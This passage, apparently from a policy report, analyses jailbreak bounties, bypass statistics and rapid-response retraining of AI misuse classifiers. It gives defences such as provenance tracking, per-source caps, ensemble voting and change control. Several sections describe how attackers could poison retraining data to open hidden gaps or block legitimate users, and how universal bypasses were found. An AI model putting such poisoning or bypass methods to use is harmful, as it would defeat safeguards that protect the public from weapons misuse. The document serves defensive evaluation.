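A later public challenge, with eight questions about chemical weapons, had a worse result. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Anthropic's later summary reports only one universal bypass, presumably because the others used different methods for different questions.

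An automated grader scored these participants' answers, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback. Someone trying to build a real weapon would have no such grader and might not notice that a bypass had produced a confident but useless reply. But a real attacker might have months to work and wouldn't have to stop when a contest closed.

Four successes among 339 people is a low rate if each attacker works alone. But if one of the four had posted the method online, everyone else could have used it without spending 33 hours. The risk of a public bypass therefore depends much more on the skill of the best person willing to share one than on the skill of the average tester.

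### The January 2026 successor

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk" bypasses, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table shows the results for the four designs they compared. Compute is relative to the older pair of classifiers, and the last column is the share of real traffic that each system refused or would have refused.

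| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Per 1,000 attempts | Compute | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifier behind a screen | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer high-risk bypasses per attempt than the older pair (the counts in the table give 2.1). The exchange classifier requires the most compute of any design in the table. The final system performed better and adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

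With so few failures, luck could explain much of the difference. If the exchange classifier and the older pair were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time. That estimate treats each attempt as independent, which overstates the evidence because one person may make thousands of similar attempts. The direction of the result is believable, since the new design addressed weaknesses that testers had already found, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

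Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk bypass, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal bypass. However, the number of bypasses a test finds depends on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal bypass for the version with a screen, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

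Bypasses often make the model less capable, but by very different amounts. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one bypass and 32% under another. A developer that counts only successful attacks would treat these two bypasses as equal, although the first leaves an attacker with a much more capable model.

The test results also give a rough idea of how often bypasses might appear. At one high-risk bypass per 1,736 hours, outsiders who together spent 1,000 hours a month searching (an invented figure) would find one about every 53 days, close to the 60 days in the earlier example. This estimate rests on a single failure, so the true interval could easily be several times longer or shorter. But a popular model still needs faster repairs than an obscure one with the same classifier, because more people will be searching for ways around it.

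### Bug bounties and automated red teaming

A bug bounty keeps people searching for bypasses after release. In February 2026 Anthropic was paying up to $45,000 for a new universal bypass, up from a maximum of $26,000 in May 2025. Anthropic estimated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour at the older rate. More than 100 people a month were taking part. They try to get answers to eight biological questions that the classifiers should block, and they can earn smaller sums for bypasses that aren't universal.

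The bounty works as evidence only if people who find a bypass would rather report it than sell or use it. Anthropic looks for signs that universal bypasses sell for more elsewhere, which would be a reason to raise its bounty payments. The programme is also limited by its eight questions. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that some questions are easier than others to get past a classifier, so an attacker's real questions might be easier than these eight.

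Anthropic generally runs a separate bounty on a new system before making a significant change to its classifiers. People need weeks to search thoroughly, which is a problem when the change is an urgent fix. Automated red teaming, in which AI systems search for bypasses, can be much faster. By October 2026, Anthropic's own searches had at least matched those of all its bounty participants combined.

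This makes it more practical to attack every retrained classifier before release, as well as the first one. But the milestone compares two ways of searching, so an outsider can't use it to learn how many bypasses remain, and a developer could meet it with a weak classifier as easily as with a strong one. Attackers can automate their searches too. An automated tester built from the same family of models as the classifier may miss some of the same attacks, so it makes sense to keep paying human testers.

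### Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and Google

The nearest 2026 figure for OpenAI is how long it took to bypass a model's safeguards. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, reports that in April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also developed a bypass for Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

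Six hours is much shorter than the 33 hours that the quickest of the four successful participants needed in Anthropic's public challenge, but the institute's testers are government specialists, and the two tests used different systems and questions. The testers seem to account for much of the gap, since they also broke Anthropic's newer model, Fable 5, within hours.

CNAS links the institute's success to a stronger attack technique that the institute developed in February 2026, a month after Cunningham and colleagues published their results. Their count of one failure in 198,000 attempts measured what attackers could do at the time, so stronger attacks could make it out of date even if the classifier got no worse.

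To compare the three companies, an assessor would need to know who attacked each company's system, for how long, how many questions the attackers got answered and in how much detail. Under Google's framework, test results count as evidence that attackers are unlikely to succeed, so an assessor could reasonably ask for these details about Google's models too.

The companies would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon and several other companies reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the US government treated it as serious enough to restrict access to the model. Without an agreed scale, neither side could show whether the bypass counted as a failure.

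CNAS proposes rating each bypass on how many kinds of request it works for, whether it keeps working through long conversations and agentic tasks, how dangerous the resulting answers are, and how many people could obtain it. Anthropic has published its own proposed severity scale and opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity bypasses of Fable 5. Either scale would improve a safety commitment, provided the developer decided which level counts as failure before anyone reported a bypass.

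### Why 300 clean tests don't bound an attacker's success

A developer might test its classifier on 300 harmful requests, see it block all of them, and report a failure rate below 1%. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of blocking all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a rate much above 1% would probably have produced at least one failure. In general, after *n* random tests with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

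The rule requires the tests to be independent random draws from the requests that the classifier will face in use, but attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose a classifier fails only on one odd style of request that makes up one in a million of the requests the tester draws from. Three hundred random tests would miss it 99.97% of the time. An attacker who discovers that style can use it for every request, and the classifier would then fail every time against that attacker, even though its failure rate on the tester's requests is one in a million.

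More random tests would shrink the first number but not change the second. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran about 10,000 attack prompts and blocked 99.7% of them. It made the prompts by applying known bypass techniques to only 25 questions. The result is good evidence that the classifiers could handle those techniques, but we can't use it to set an upper limit on how often someone who invents a new one would succeed.

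A fixed set of attacks can also make a classifier look weaker than it is in practice. In Anthropic's tests on attacks saved from its bounty programme, an older system blocked 93.1% and the newer one blocked 98.3%. Yet people had spent thousands of hours attacking the older system without identifying a universal bypass. Some of the saved attacks got through, but none of them would necessarily work across a whole project.

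Random tests are much better for measuring false positives, because most ordinary users aren't trying to trigger the classifier. If a developer samples 3,000 harmless conversations from real traffic and the classifier blocks none of them, the rule of three puts the false-positive rate below about 0.1%. This is partly why developers can report such precise false-positive rates, and why those rates shouldn't make equally precise claims about attackers more credible.

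A similar calculation shows how much we can infer from Anthropic's clean public record. Anthropic knew of no public universal bypass in the nine months to February 2026. Suppose it would have noticed any that appeared, and that bypasses appear at random at a constant average rate. Then, with 95% confidence, the true rate is at most about three per nine months, or one every 90 days. If each took 6 days to fix, the system would be open to bypass at most about 7% of the time, which is within Anthropic's estimate, but if each took 30 days, it could be open up to about a third of the time, which is well outside it.

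The clean record therefore supports the estimate only if repairs are fast, and the weakness Anthropic reported was slow repairs. Both suppositions are also generous, because Anthropic doubted whether its searchers had reached every forum, and the stronger attack technique arrived the same month, so the rate probably didn't stay steady.

After a classifier is retrained, earlier test results still show that the developer's methods tend to produce robust classifiers, as long as those methods and the training data remain trustworthy. Anthropic's training data can include whatever its bounty participants submit.

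## Checking who can influence the retraining

To retrain a misuse classifier, the developer notices an attack, confirms that it produces a harmful answer, expands it into many similar examples, adds these to the training set, and trains the classifier again. An outsider usually writes the attack that starts this process. Anyone relying on the retrained classifier therefore needs to know whose attacks the developer trains on, and how far one person's attacks can change the classifier.

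Anthropic finds attacks through the bug bounty, forum searches, monitoring and red-teaming already described. It presumably knows who the bounty participants are, because it has to pay them, but it may know almost nothing about someone who posts a bypass on a forum.

| Step | What happens | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A report, forum post or flagged conversation reaches the developer | Anyone who can send or post an attack |
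| Confirm | A person or a model checks that the attack produces a harmful answer | The attack's author, and whoever decides what counts as harmful |
| Expand | A language model writes variations on the attack | The attack's author, whose example the model imitates |
| Add | The developer mixes the variations with harmless conversations | The developer, and the people who wrote those conversations |
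| Learn | The developer trains the classifier and sets its cutoff | The developer |

The confirmation step protects the training set less than it appears to, because an attack confirmed to work can still teach the classifier something false.

### Where the method came from

The expansion step goes back to November 2024, when Peng, Michael and colleagues published *Rapid Response*. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even the best new defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers put less effort into building a defence that resists everything, and more into spotting new bypasses and quickly blocking whatever resembles them.

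The researchers tested six known attack strategies against three language models, each behind a classifier that read the user's request. For each strategy, they gave the defence one or a few successful attacks, and a language model wrote about 1,000 variations spread across different harmful requests. They trained the classifier on these variations and on harmless conversations from WildChat, then tested it on new attacks that used the same strategies or altered versions of them.

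The researchers compared five ways of using the variations, and retraining the classifier worked best. With only one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% and of the altered versions by 93.6%. The number of variations mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained the classifier only on the original examples, repeated to match the volume, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variations.

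These results are two years old and come from much weaker models than today's. The experiment also assumed that the developer could recognise successful attacks afterwards. Peng and colleagues warned that rapid response may be inadequate if a single harmful answer can cause great damage, or if the developer notices the attack too late. They added that attackers who knew how the system worked might design attacks to exploit it.

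Anthropic reported using this method in May 2025, in the retraining test described earlier. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) says OpenAI has proposed a similar system for AI agents. Google's framework mentions detecting and patching bypasses, which may or may not involve retraining.

### How poisoning can block users or open a gap

Poisoning means corrupting a classifier by getting misleading examples into its training data. It can make the classifier block harmless exchanges or miss harmful ones.

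False positives induced by an attacker hurt legitimate users first. Someone might want a classifier to block questions about a competitor's product or a whole field of research. If the subject is narrow enough, the developer may not notice. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million conversations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% gave about 10,000 false alarms. If a poisoned classifier also blocks every conversation about a subject that makes up one in 10,000 of the total, it adds about 1,000 false alarms. The overall rate rises only to 0.11%, even though nobody can get an answer on that subject.

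If the damage is broad enough to notice, the developer will be under pressure to raise the classifier's cutoff, which lets more harmful exchanges through. The cutoff could even rise without anyone deciding to loosen the classifier. Peng and colleagues, for example, reset the cutoff after retraining so that the refusal rate matched the original system's. That is a sensible way to protect ordinary users, but if poisoned examples had made harmless conversations look more dangerous, it would also have weakened the classifier against real attacks.

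The developer gets much less warning of induced false negatives. The classifier still blocks most attacks and lets ordinary users through, but it misses harmful requests that have a feature the attacker chose. Complaints don't rise, because only people who know about the gap benefit from it. This is worse for a safety commitment because the developer could honestly report good test results for months while the gap stayed open.

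Retraining can also raise false positives without an attacker, as it did for advanced biology questions in Anthropic's test. The company thought it could probably fix this by adding harmless biology examples. A rise in false positives is therefore a reason to look at the new training data, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with it.

### Spam filters, antivirus products and intrusion detectors

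Spam filters had this problem long before developers used language models as classifiers. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) studied SpamBayes, a popular filter that learned from the mail its users received. They assumed that an organisation retrained it periodically, perhaps every week, and that an attacker could send some of the messages. When the attacker controlled 101 of about 10,000 training messages, roughly 1%, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that it would have been useless to most users. Users might then switch it off, which would let the spam through as well.

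A more targeted version of the attack kept one chosen message out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time, if the attacker knew enough about it. A company bidding for a contract could use this to hide a rival's offer.

In these experiments, the attacker's messages were always correctly labelled as spam when the filter learned from them, so the attacker never had to get one mislabelled. A bypass report could work the same way, since the developer can correctly confirm that an attack is harmful and still learn the wrong lesson from it.

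Attackers have also tried this on working systems. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's defences against abuse, describes at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through. Bursztein gave no figures for how well these attempts worked, so they are better evidence that spammers want to skew the filter than that they damaged it. He concluded that developers should expect attackers to abuse any feedback mechanism.

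Antivirus companies ran into the opposite problem when bad samples made their products block good files. In August 2015, Reuters reported allegations by two anonymous former employees that Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, had spent more than a decade tricking rivals' products into treating harmless files as malicious. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, according to the report, which iTnews carried as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said an unknown party had done the same to its own products in 2012.

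The antivirus companies' own accounts leave little doubt that someone was feeding them bad samples, though nobody has settled who was responsible. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus product quarantined harmless printer software because it closely resembled an altered copy that the company had earlier judged malicious. Over the following months, Microsoft found thousands of harmless files that someone had altered to look malicious. Dennis Batchelder, its director of anti-malware research, said that the whole industry was vulnerable because "our systems were based on trust". AVG's former chief technology officer described about four waves of bad samples a year for four years.

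Antivirus companies shared samples and verdicts to respond faster to new threats, but this also helped errors spread. In 2010, Kaspersky publicised an experiment in which it had labelled ten harmless files as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had done the same. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported a similar test by Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company. Dr.Web's chief executive, Boris Sharov, said the company sent a testing laboratory some slightly modified clean files and told the laboratory they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products did. AI developers could spread errors in the same way if they shared bypass examples and trained on them without checking them.

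*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) shows how long a bad example can affect a detector. The researchers trained a network attack detector in four rounds, adding new kinds of attack each time. A detector trained only on the latest attacks forgets the earlier ones, so they kept a store of old examples and included them in every update. This worked very well while the store was clean.

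They then corrupted the store by giving every example a wrong label, and the detector's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, which any operator would notice. When they instead planted a hidden marker in some of the examples, overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but nearly all attacks carrying the marker got through.

Both tests assumed that the attacker already had access to the store. The collapse happened even when the store held only 1% of the earlier data, but every label in the store was wrong, so the test doesn't show that corrupting 1% of the training data is enough to cause a collapse. For the hidden marker, six of the nine measurements put the attackers' success rate between 95% and 100%. The other three came out above 100%, which is impossible, and the researchers traced this to flaws in how they had estimated the rate. The results are still good evidence that a developer can't rely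 on overall accuracy to find a planted gap, and that one corrupted store can affect every later update.

The closest evidence for misuse classifiers comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that corrupting about 1% of the training data in a laboratory copy of a rapid response pipeline was enough to cause large errors in either direction. They did not show this on a production system, which may have checks that the copy lacked. Before publishing, they also told the developers they thought might be affected. Even so, a developer that retrains on outsiders' attacks should have to explain why the result doesn't apply to its own system.

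### Tracing, limiting and testing new examples

A developer can start by recording where each training example came from. For a generated variation, the record should identify the original attack, who submitted it and through which channel, who confirmed it, and which model wrote the variation. Without this record, a developer that discovers a malicious source can delete the original submission but may leave hundreds of its variations in the training set. The developer should also keep records for the harmless conversations, which shape the classifier too, and outside auditors would need all of these records.

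With good records, the developer can also measure each source's influence by retraining without it. At the speed Anthropic reported for building and evaluating a classifier, doing this for each of 100 bounty participants would take roughly 150 to 270 hours, or about a day with ten runs in parallel. If removing one person's submissions changes how the classifier treats a whole subject, someone should review those submissions before the update goes live.

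The developer can also limit how much any one source contributes. Bursztein recommended capping the number of examples from each user, or giving each further example from the same user less weight. If corrupting 1% of the data were enough to do damage, a cap of 0.1% per source would force an attacker to control at least ten sources. The developer has to apply the cap after expanding the data, because one submission may become 1,000 examples.

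A source can have a large influence on retraining even if the number of examples it supplies is capped. In one of Nelson and colleagues' tests, the attacker's messages were 2% of the total but contained more than six times as much text as all the others combined. A percentage cap also allows more poisoned examples as the training set grows, and a small number can be enough to do harm. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 100 poisoned examples affected a language model across many tasks. A developer should probably limit the total volume of text and the absolute number of examples as well as the percentage.

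Caps also make it harder to learn from a new attack. When Peng and colleagues gave their system one example of each of six strategies, each example made up about a sixth of all the attack data, which a 0.1% cap would have ruled out. A developer could partly avoid this problem by having its own testers work out how a reported attack operates and write their own examples, so that the outsider's text never enters the training set. This takes longer, and the testers might misunderstand the attack.

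Caps depend on the developer being able to tell sources apart, which is difficult when people can open several accounts. Bursztein noted that per-account limits encourage attackers to create fake accounts and buy stolen ones. A cap therefore works better for paid bounty participants whose identities the developer has checked than for anonymous users of a public service.

Screening is meant to remove bad examples before training. Nelson and colleagues measured how each new message changed the filter's accuracy and rejected those that lowered it a lot, which stopped some of their attacks. AVG said the waves of bad samples it received ended after it set up special filters and improved its detection engine. But a screen that looks for a drop in overall accuracy would probably miss an example that affects only one narrow subject.

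Huang and colleagues tested a screen in which a language model inspected each submission before expansion. It missed 10.3% of the corrupted submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. If each corrupted submission had an independent 10.3% chance of getting through, someone who sent ten would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one past the screen. One might not be enough to do damage, but a screen is more useful if the developer also limits how often people can submit.

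Another defence, which made one part of the pipeline harder to manipulate, did better. In one test it cut an induced false-positive rate from 98% to zero, but Huang and colleagues expect stronger attackers to get around it.

Delaying retraining gives the developer time to compare reports, look for coordinated submissions, and see whether an independent tester finds the same attack, but it also leaves a working bypass open for longer. In the earlier example of a new public bypass every 60 days and a 6-day repair, holding each new example for a week before training on it would raise the share of time the system is open from 10% to about 22%, which is more than Anthropic's estimate allows.

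A temporary fix can reduce this drawback. Peng and colleagues also tested a method in which a language model writes text-matching rules to block inputs resembling a known attack. After one example per strategy, the rules cut attack success more than fifteenfold, though they were noticeably less effective against altered versions of the attacks. A developer could add such a rule within hours, then check the source before retraining the classifier. The rule might block some harmless requests, but staff can read and remove it, which they can't easily do with something a classifier has learned.

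A clean reference test runs the new classifier on a fixed set of cases that outsiders have not influenced. Bursztein called this set a "golden dataset" and recommended that it contain both known attacks and normal content. A classifier that fails the test would not go live. He also advised running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic to see how many decisions change, which may reveal problems that the fixed set doesn't cover. Change control, the rules for approving updates, covers which of these changes are acceptable.

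Antivirus companies do a similar check, scanning collections of known good files to make sure an update doesn't flag them. Sharov said that Dr.Web still had false positives because nobody can collect every clean file. A developer can't collect every harmless conversation either. A random reference set of 10,000 conversations would contain, on average, one about the one-in-10,000 subject in the earlier example, and more than a third of such sets would contain none. The developer should therefore collect cases subject by subject, and collect extra cases in fields such as virology, where false positives are most likely to hurt legitimate users.

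Reference tests are much weaker against a hidden gap, because the developer would have to include the attacker's chosen feature in the tests without knowing what it is. Comparing the old and new classifiers on live traffic won't reveal the gap either if the attacker waits until after the update to use it.

### Voting among classifiers trained on separate data

Having several classifiers vote limits the damage from bad training examples even if the developer never identifies them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divided a training set into separate parts, trained one classifier on each, and took the classifiers' most common answer for each new case. An example's content alone determines which part it goes into, so adding an example doesn't move the others and can affect only one classifier.

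Suppose a developer trains 101 classifiers, and 80 vote to block a request while 21 vote to allow it. If an attacker corrupts 29 of the classifiers that voted to block, so that they vote to allow, the count becomes 51 to 50 and the system still blocks the request. Corrupting one more would let the request through. The developer can therefore guarantee that adding 29 examples will not change this decision, whatever they contain.

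In general, an attacker can't change the result by corrupting fewer classifiers than half the winning margin. The guarantee is therefore strongest where the classifiers agree and weakest on borderline requests. It also applies to one decision at a time, so a developer should report how many decisions on a relevant test set would stay the same if a given number of classifiers were corrupted.

The developer has to divide the data by original source before expanding it. If it first turned one submission into 1,000 variations and then assigned each by its content, the variations would almost certainly reach all 101 classifiers, about ten in each. One person would then influence every vote, and the guarantee would cover only 29 of the variations, not all 1,000. If the developer assigns the submission to one part and keeps all its variations there, that person can influence only one classifier.

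The developer should put everything else from the same person into the same part, or a series of submissions would spread just as widely. An attacker with many identities could still reach many classifiers. If the developer assigned sources at random, about 48 identities would, on average, reach 30 of the 80 classifiers that voted to block. So the guarantee depends on how well the developer can recognise accounts that belong to the same person. It also fails if the classifiers share other data that an attacker can influence, such as a common set of harmless conversations.

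Developers could set the number of votes needed to block a request according to which error they fear more. Suppose the system blocked a request whenever at least 21 of the 101 classifiers voted to block it. An attacker would then have to corrupt 60 of the 80 classifiers, instead of 30, to get the harmful request through. But to block a harmless request that normally gets five votes, the attacker would need only 16 more, instead of 46. A lower threshold makes hidden gaps harder to create but false positives easier, so a developer that chose one would need better protection for legitimate users.

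The guarantees are often small in practice. On a simple set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the number was nine. Each classifier learns from only a fraction of the data, which makes it less accurate, and the classifiers disagree more often on a hard task. If Anthropic's 16,000 saved attack prompts were split among 101 classifiers, each would get fewer than 160 before expansion. Running so many classifiers on every request would also be expensive unless each were very small.

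A developer could use fewer classifiers. If five all agree, an attacker could corrupt any two without changing the result. This protection is modest, but it would stop a single malicious participant, which one classifier trained on everyone's submissions can't guarantee.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes another form of voting, which trains each classifier on a random sample of the data. Because the samples are random, they can overlap, and the guarantee is probabilistic. All these methods rely on the assumption, noted in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), that poisoned examples make up only a small part of the training set. This is plausible for a large collection of ordinary messages but less obvious for a collection of new bypasses, since a few skilled people may have written most of them.

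A developer that can't offer a guarantee isn't necessarily in serious danger. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) reports that one of the best voting methods, using 1,200 classifiers on handwritten digits, couldn't guarantee any of its results once an attacker controlled 1% of the data. Yet the strongest known attack of that general kind, using 3% of the data, only cut the accuracy of an ordinary network without voting from over 99% to about 90%. A guarantee has to cover the worst possible attack, which may be far worse than any that exists. But that known attack aimed to lower overall accuracy, so its average effect is weak evidence of how much damage a more targeted attack could do on a single subject.

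### Whether speed, breadth and resistance conflict

Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim that rapid-response systems face a "three-sided security dilemma" and can't adapt quickly, generalise well and resist manipulated training data all at once. They assert this in the paper's closing impact statement and offer no proof.

Rapid response is fast because the developer can act on one example, and its protection is broad because a model turns that example into many. Both features increase the influence of whoever wrote the original, which is a good reason to take the claim seriously. Several of the defences above give up some speed or breadth to reduce that influence. Delay slows the repair, a cap leaves fewer variations to learn from, and voting gives each classifier less data.

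But research on the limits of poisoning suggests this is a matter of degree. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best possible method needs *n* clean examples to get a case right, then a training set of *N* examples can tolerate at most about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. With more than that, a random sample of *n* examples would usually contain a poisoned one. If *N* is 16,000, a task that takes 1,000 examples to learn could tolerate around 16 poisoned examples, while one that takes 100 could tolerate around 160. These figures are rough because the conjecture leaves out a constant factor and nobody has proved it in general.

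If the conjecture is right, learning from fewer examples raises the limit on how much poisoning a system can tolerate. This suggests that fast learning and resistance to poisoning don't always conflict, provided that the examples come from independent sources. A thousand variations on one person's attack should count as one source, however much they enlarge the training set.

The conflict is therefore sharpest when only one person has reported a new kind of attack. The developer has no other examples to weigh against that report, so it can trust the report, wait for a second one, or have its own staff investigate. Once several independent people have reported the same attack, or the developer's testers have reproduced it, the developer can learn from it broadly while relying much less on any one source.

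A developer can therefore mostly achieve all three properties, though not in the first few hours. It can block the reported attack with a narrow, temporary rule, check where the report came from, and then retrain on examples from several sources. Until the retraining is done, attackers who alter the bypass may get past the temporary rule, and a developer that promises fast repairs should count that time as exposure. Retraining immediately on a single stranger's submission may close the bypass sooner, but it lets that stranger help decide what the classifier blocks.

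## Deciding whether a retrained classifier may go live

Retraining on a reported attack fixes a known weakness but produces a new classifier that nobody has tested. Change control rules specify which tests an updated classifier must pass before it goes live and who must approve it. Without these rules, a developer could in good faith publish excellent test results for a classifier it replaced months ago.

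A retrained classifier can block more attacks overall while missing some that the old one caught, and comparing totals won't reveal this. Suppose the old classifier blocked 980 of 1,000 saved attacks and the retrained one blocks 985 (invented figures). The new classifier could have caught 15 attacks that the old one missed and missed 10 that the old one caught. Anyone who knows one of those 10 attacks can now use it to get answers that the old classifier would have blocked.

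Retraining a classifier to catch a new attack changes weights that also store what it learned about earlier attacks, so it can alter decisions on unrelated requests. Small risks also add up over many updates. If each update had a 2% chance of introducing a serious vulnerability, a developer that updated its classifier 20 times a year would have about a one-in-three chance of introducing at least one.

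### Whether an updated filter keeps its earlier protection

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a filter for customer-service assistants that they developed with the toll-road operator Transurban. The filter labels each message safe or unsafe, and a message that looks unlike its training data triggers an update. They built the filter on GPT-2, a language model tiny by current standards, and compared it with LlamaGuard, a widely used filter from Meta.

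The researchers used ten families of known attacks. They updated the filter on some examples from each family, one at a time, and held back 50 for testing. In the median case, the filter reached its best block rate after two updates. Its F1 score on ordinary messages, which falls when a filter misses unsafe messages or raises false alarms, stayed at about 85%, within half a point of where it began. The best LlamaGuard version scored 80% after the same kind of updating.

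The median F1 score was 85% when the researchers adjusted only a small set of parameters and 80% when they retrained all of them. With both methods, the filter blocked 100% of the new attacks in the median family. A developer that tested only the new attack would therefore have thought the two updates equally good, although full retraining had made the filter noticeably worse on ordinary messages.

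In those tests the researchers reset the filter before each new family, so the 85% is for a filter trained on only one. In a more realistic test, they trained a single filter on all ten families in turn, and it blocked every held-back attack. When they stopped training on each family once the filter was blocking 95%, it blocked 98% of held-back attacks on average. Yang and colleagues concluded that the filter retains what it learned about earlier attacks.

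Their test doesn't show that the filter remembers earlier families because, as they describe it, they scored each family just after the filter had learned it. To detect forgetting, they would have had to test the first family again after the tenth. A complete record would have one score after the first family, two after the second and so on, making 55 in all. They report ten, and forgetting could appear only in the other 45.

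The updates used only attacks that the filter had correctly flagged as unusual. In deployment, an odd but harmless message could also trigger an update. Blocking all 50 attacks is compatible with a true block rate as low as about 94%. The experiment is good evidence that a careful update can preserve performance on ordinary messages, but weak evidence that a filter updated many times still blocks the first attacks it was trained on.

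### The tests, in order

A review should start with the developer freezing everything that affects the classifier's decisions, including its weights, its cutoff and the written rules behind its training data, and giving the combination a version number. If an engineer adjusts the cutoff after the tests, the results no longer apply. The version should also specify which model the classifier guards. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built, part of the classifier reads the model's internal activity, so updating the model can change what gets blocked even if nobody has retrained the classifier.

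The developer then reruns old attacks from every earlier family and compares the old and new classifiers' decisions one by one. The most useful result is a list of attacks that the old version blocked and the new one lets through. Some examples from each family must stay out of the training data permanently, because a classifier may block an example it was trained on without having learned to block similar ones.

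Tests of harmless use come next, and the developer should report them by subject, because the overall block rate can differ widely from the rate in a particular subject. An informal test on the site seconds0 put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to the launch version of Fable 5, whose classifier blocked 36% of them. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Anthropic intended much of this blocking, since it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked.

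A sample of 15 conversations can show that a classifier blocks most conversations on a subject, but not that it blocks almost none. If it blocks all 15, the true rate is unlikely to be below 80%, but if it blocks none, the true rate could still be as high as 18%. To show that an update has barely affected programmers or nurses, a developer needs hundreds or thousands of conversations from each group.

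Old attacks can't reveal most of the weaknesses that an update introduces, so people also have to search for new attacks. Anthropic's separate bug bounties before significant classifier changes are valuable because they test the new version before release. But Anthropic says it does this "in general", which allows exceptions, and its February 2026 Risk Report doesn't define "significant".

A developer could define a significant change by its effect, such as the share of decisions that differ when the old and new versions classify the same saved conversations. That measure would miss a narrow vulnerability, so any change to the written rules should probably count as significant too. Anthropic has changed its classifiers repeatedly, both to make them more robust and to reduce costs. A cost-saving update fixes no vulnerability, so there is no safety reason to rush it out without a bounty. An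 update that loosens the rules, such as the August 2026 change to Fable 5's biology classifier, needs new adversarial testing at least as much as one that tightens them.

After these tests, the developer can release the update in stages, starting with a small share of traffic. A staged release is good at revealing false positives but almost useless for revealing missed attacks. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million conversations, a trial on 1% of traffic would cover 100,000. If the update doubled the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.1%, false alarms in the trial would rise from about 50 to about 100, which the developer would notice. But if only 10 of the 10 million conversations are harmful, the trial would contain, on average, 0.1 harmful conversations.

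Meanwhile, the other 99% of traffic still goes through the old classifier and its known hole. The developer can avoid this by running both classifiers during the changeover and blocking whatever either one blocks. The update then can't open a new hole until the developer retires the old version, because the old classifier still blocks everything it blocked before. In the meantime, users face the false positives of both classifiers, and the developer pays for the extra compute.

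An update can also reach some services and miss others. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and to the versions on Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that they all block the same content.

The developer also needs a fallback in case the update fails. If the update was a security repair, restoring the previous classifier alone brings back the vulnerability that prompted it. A safer fallback is the previous classifier plus a temporary rule against the reported attack. If no such rule works, the developer can send risky requests to a less capable model or close the service.

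Finally, the developer records who approved the update, which results they saw and which tests they agreed to skip. The approver should not be the person responsible for fixing the vulnerability, because that person has the strongest reason to accept too little testing.

### What a day of delay costs

The known bypass keeps working while these tests run, but every test the developer skips raises the chance of releasing a classifier with a new bypass. The developer can roughly compare the two risks by counting days of exposure, meaning days on which a public bypass works.

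The figures here are invented. A full review of the retrained classifier takes 14 days and would catch any new bypass. A developer that skips the review can release the classifier after one day, but has a 10% chance of opening a new public bypass that lasts 30 days, which adds 3 days of expected exposure. The developer could instead spend one day writing a temporary patch that stops 90% of attempts to use the reported bypass, and keep it in place during the review. If only the person who reported that bypass knows about it, each day of exposure to it counts as a tenth of a day of exposure to a public one, to allow for the chance that someone else has found it.

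| Option | Exposure from a public bypass | Exposure from a private bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Full review, then release | 14 days | 1.4 days |
| Release after one day, without review | 4 days | 3.1 days |
| Temporary patch after one day, then full review | 2.3 days | 0.23 days |

Waiting for the full review is the worst choice if the bypass is public, but skipping the review is the worst if it is private. In the private case, a developer who skips the review risks replacing a bypass that one person knows with one that everybody knows. With these figures, reviewing first is better than skipping the review whenever a day of exposure to the existing bypass is less than about a quarter as dangerous as a day of exposure to a public one.

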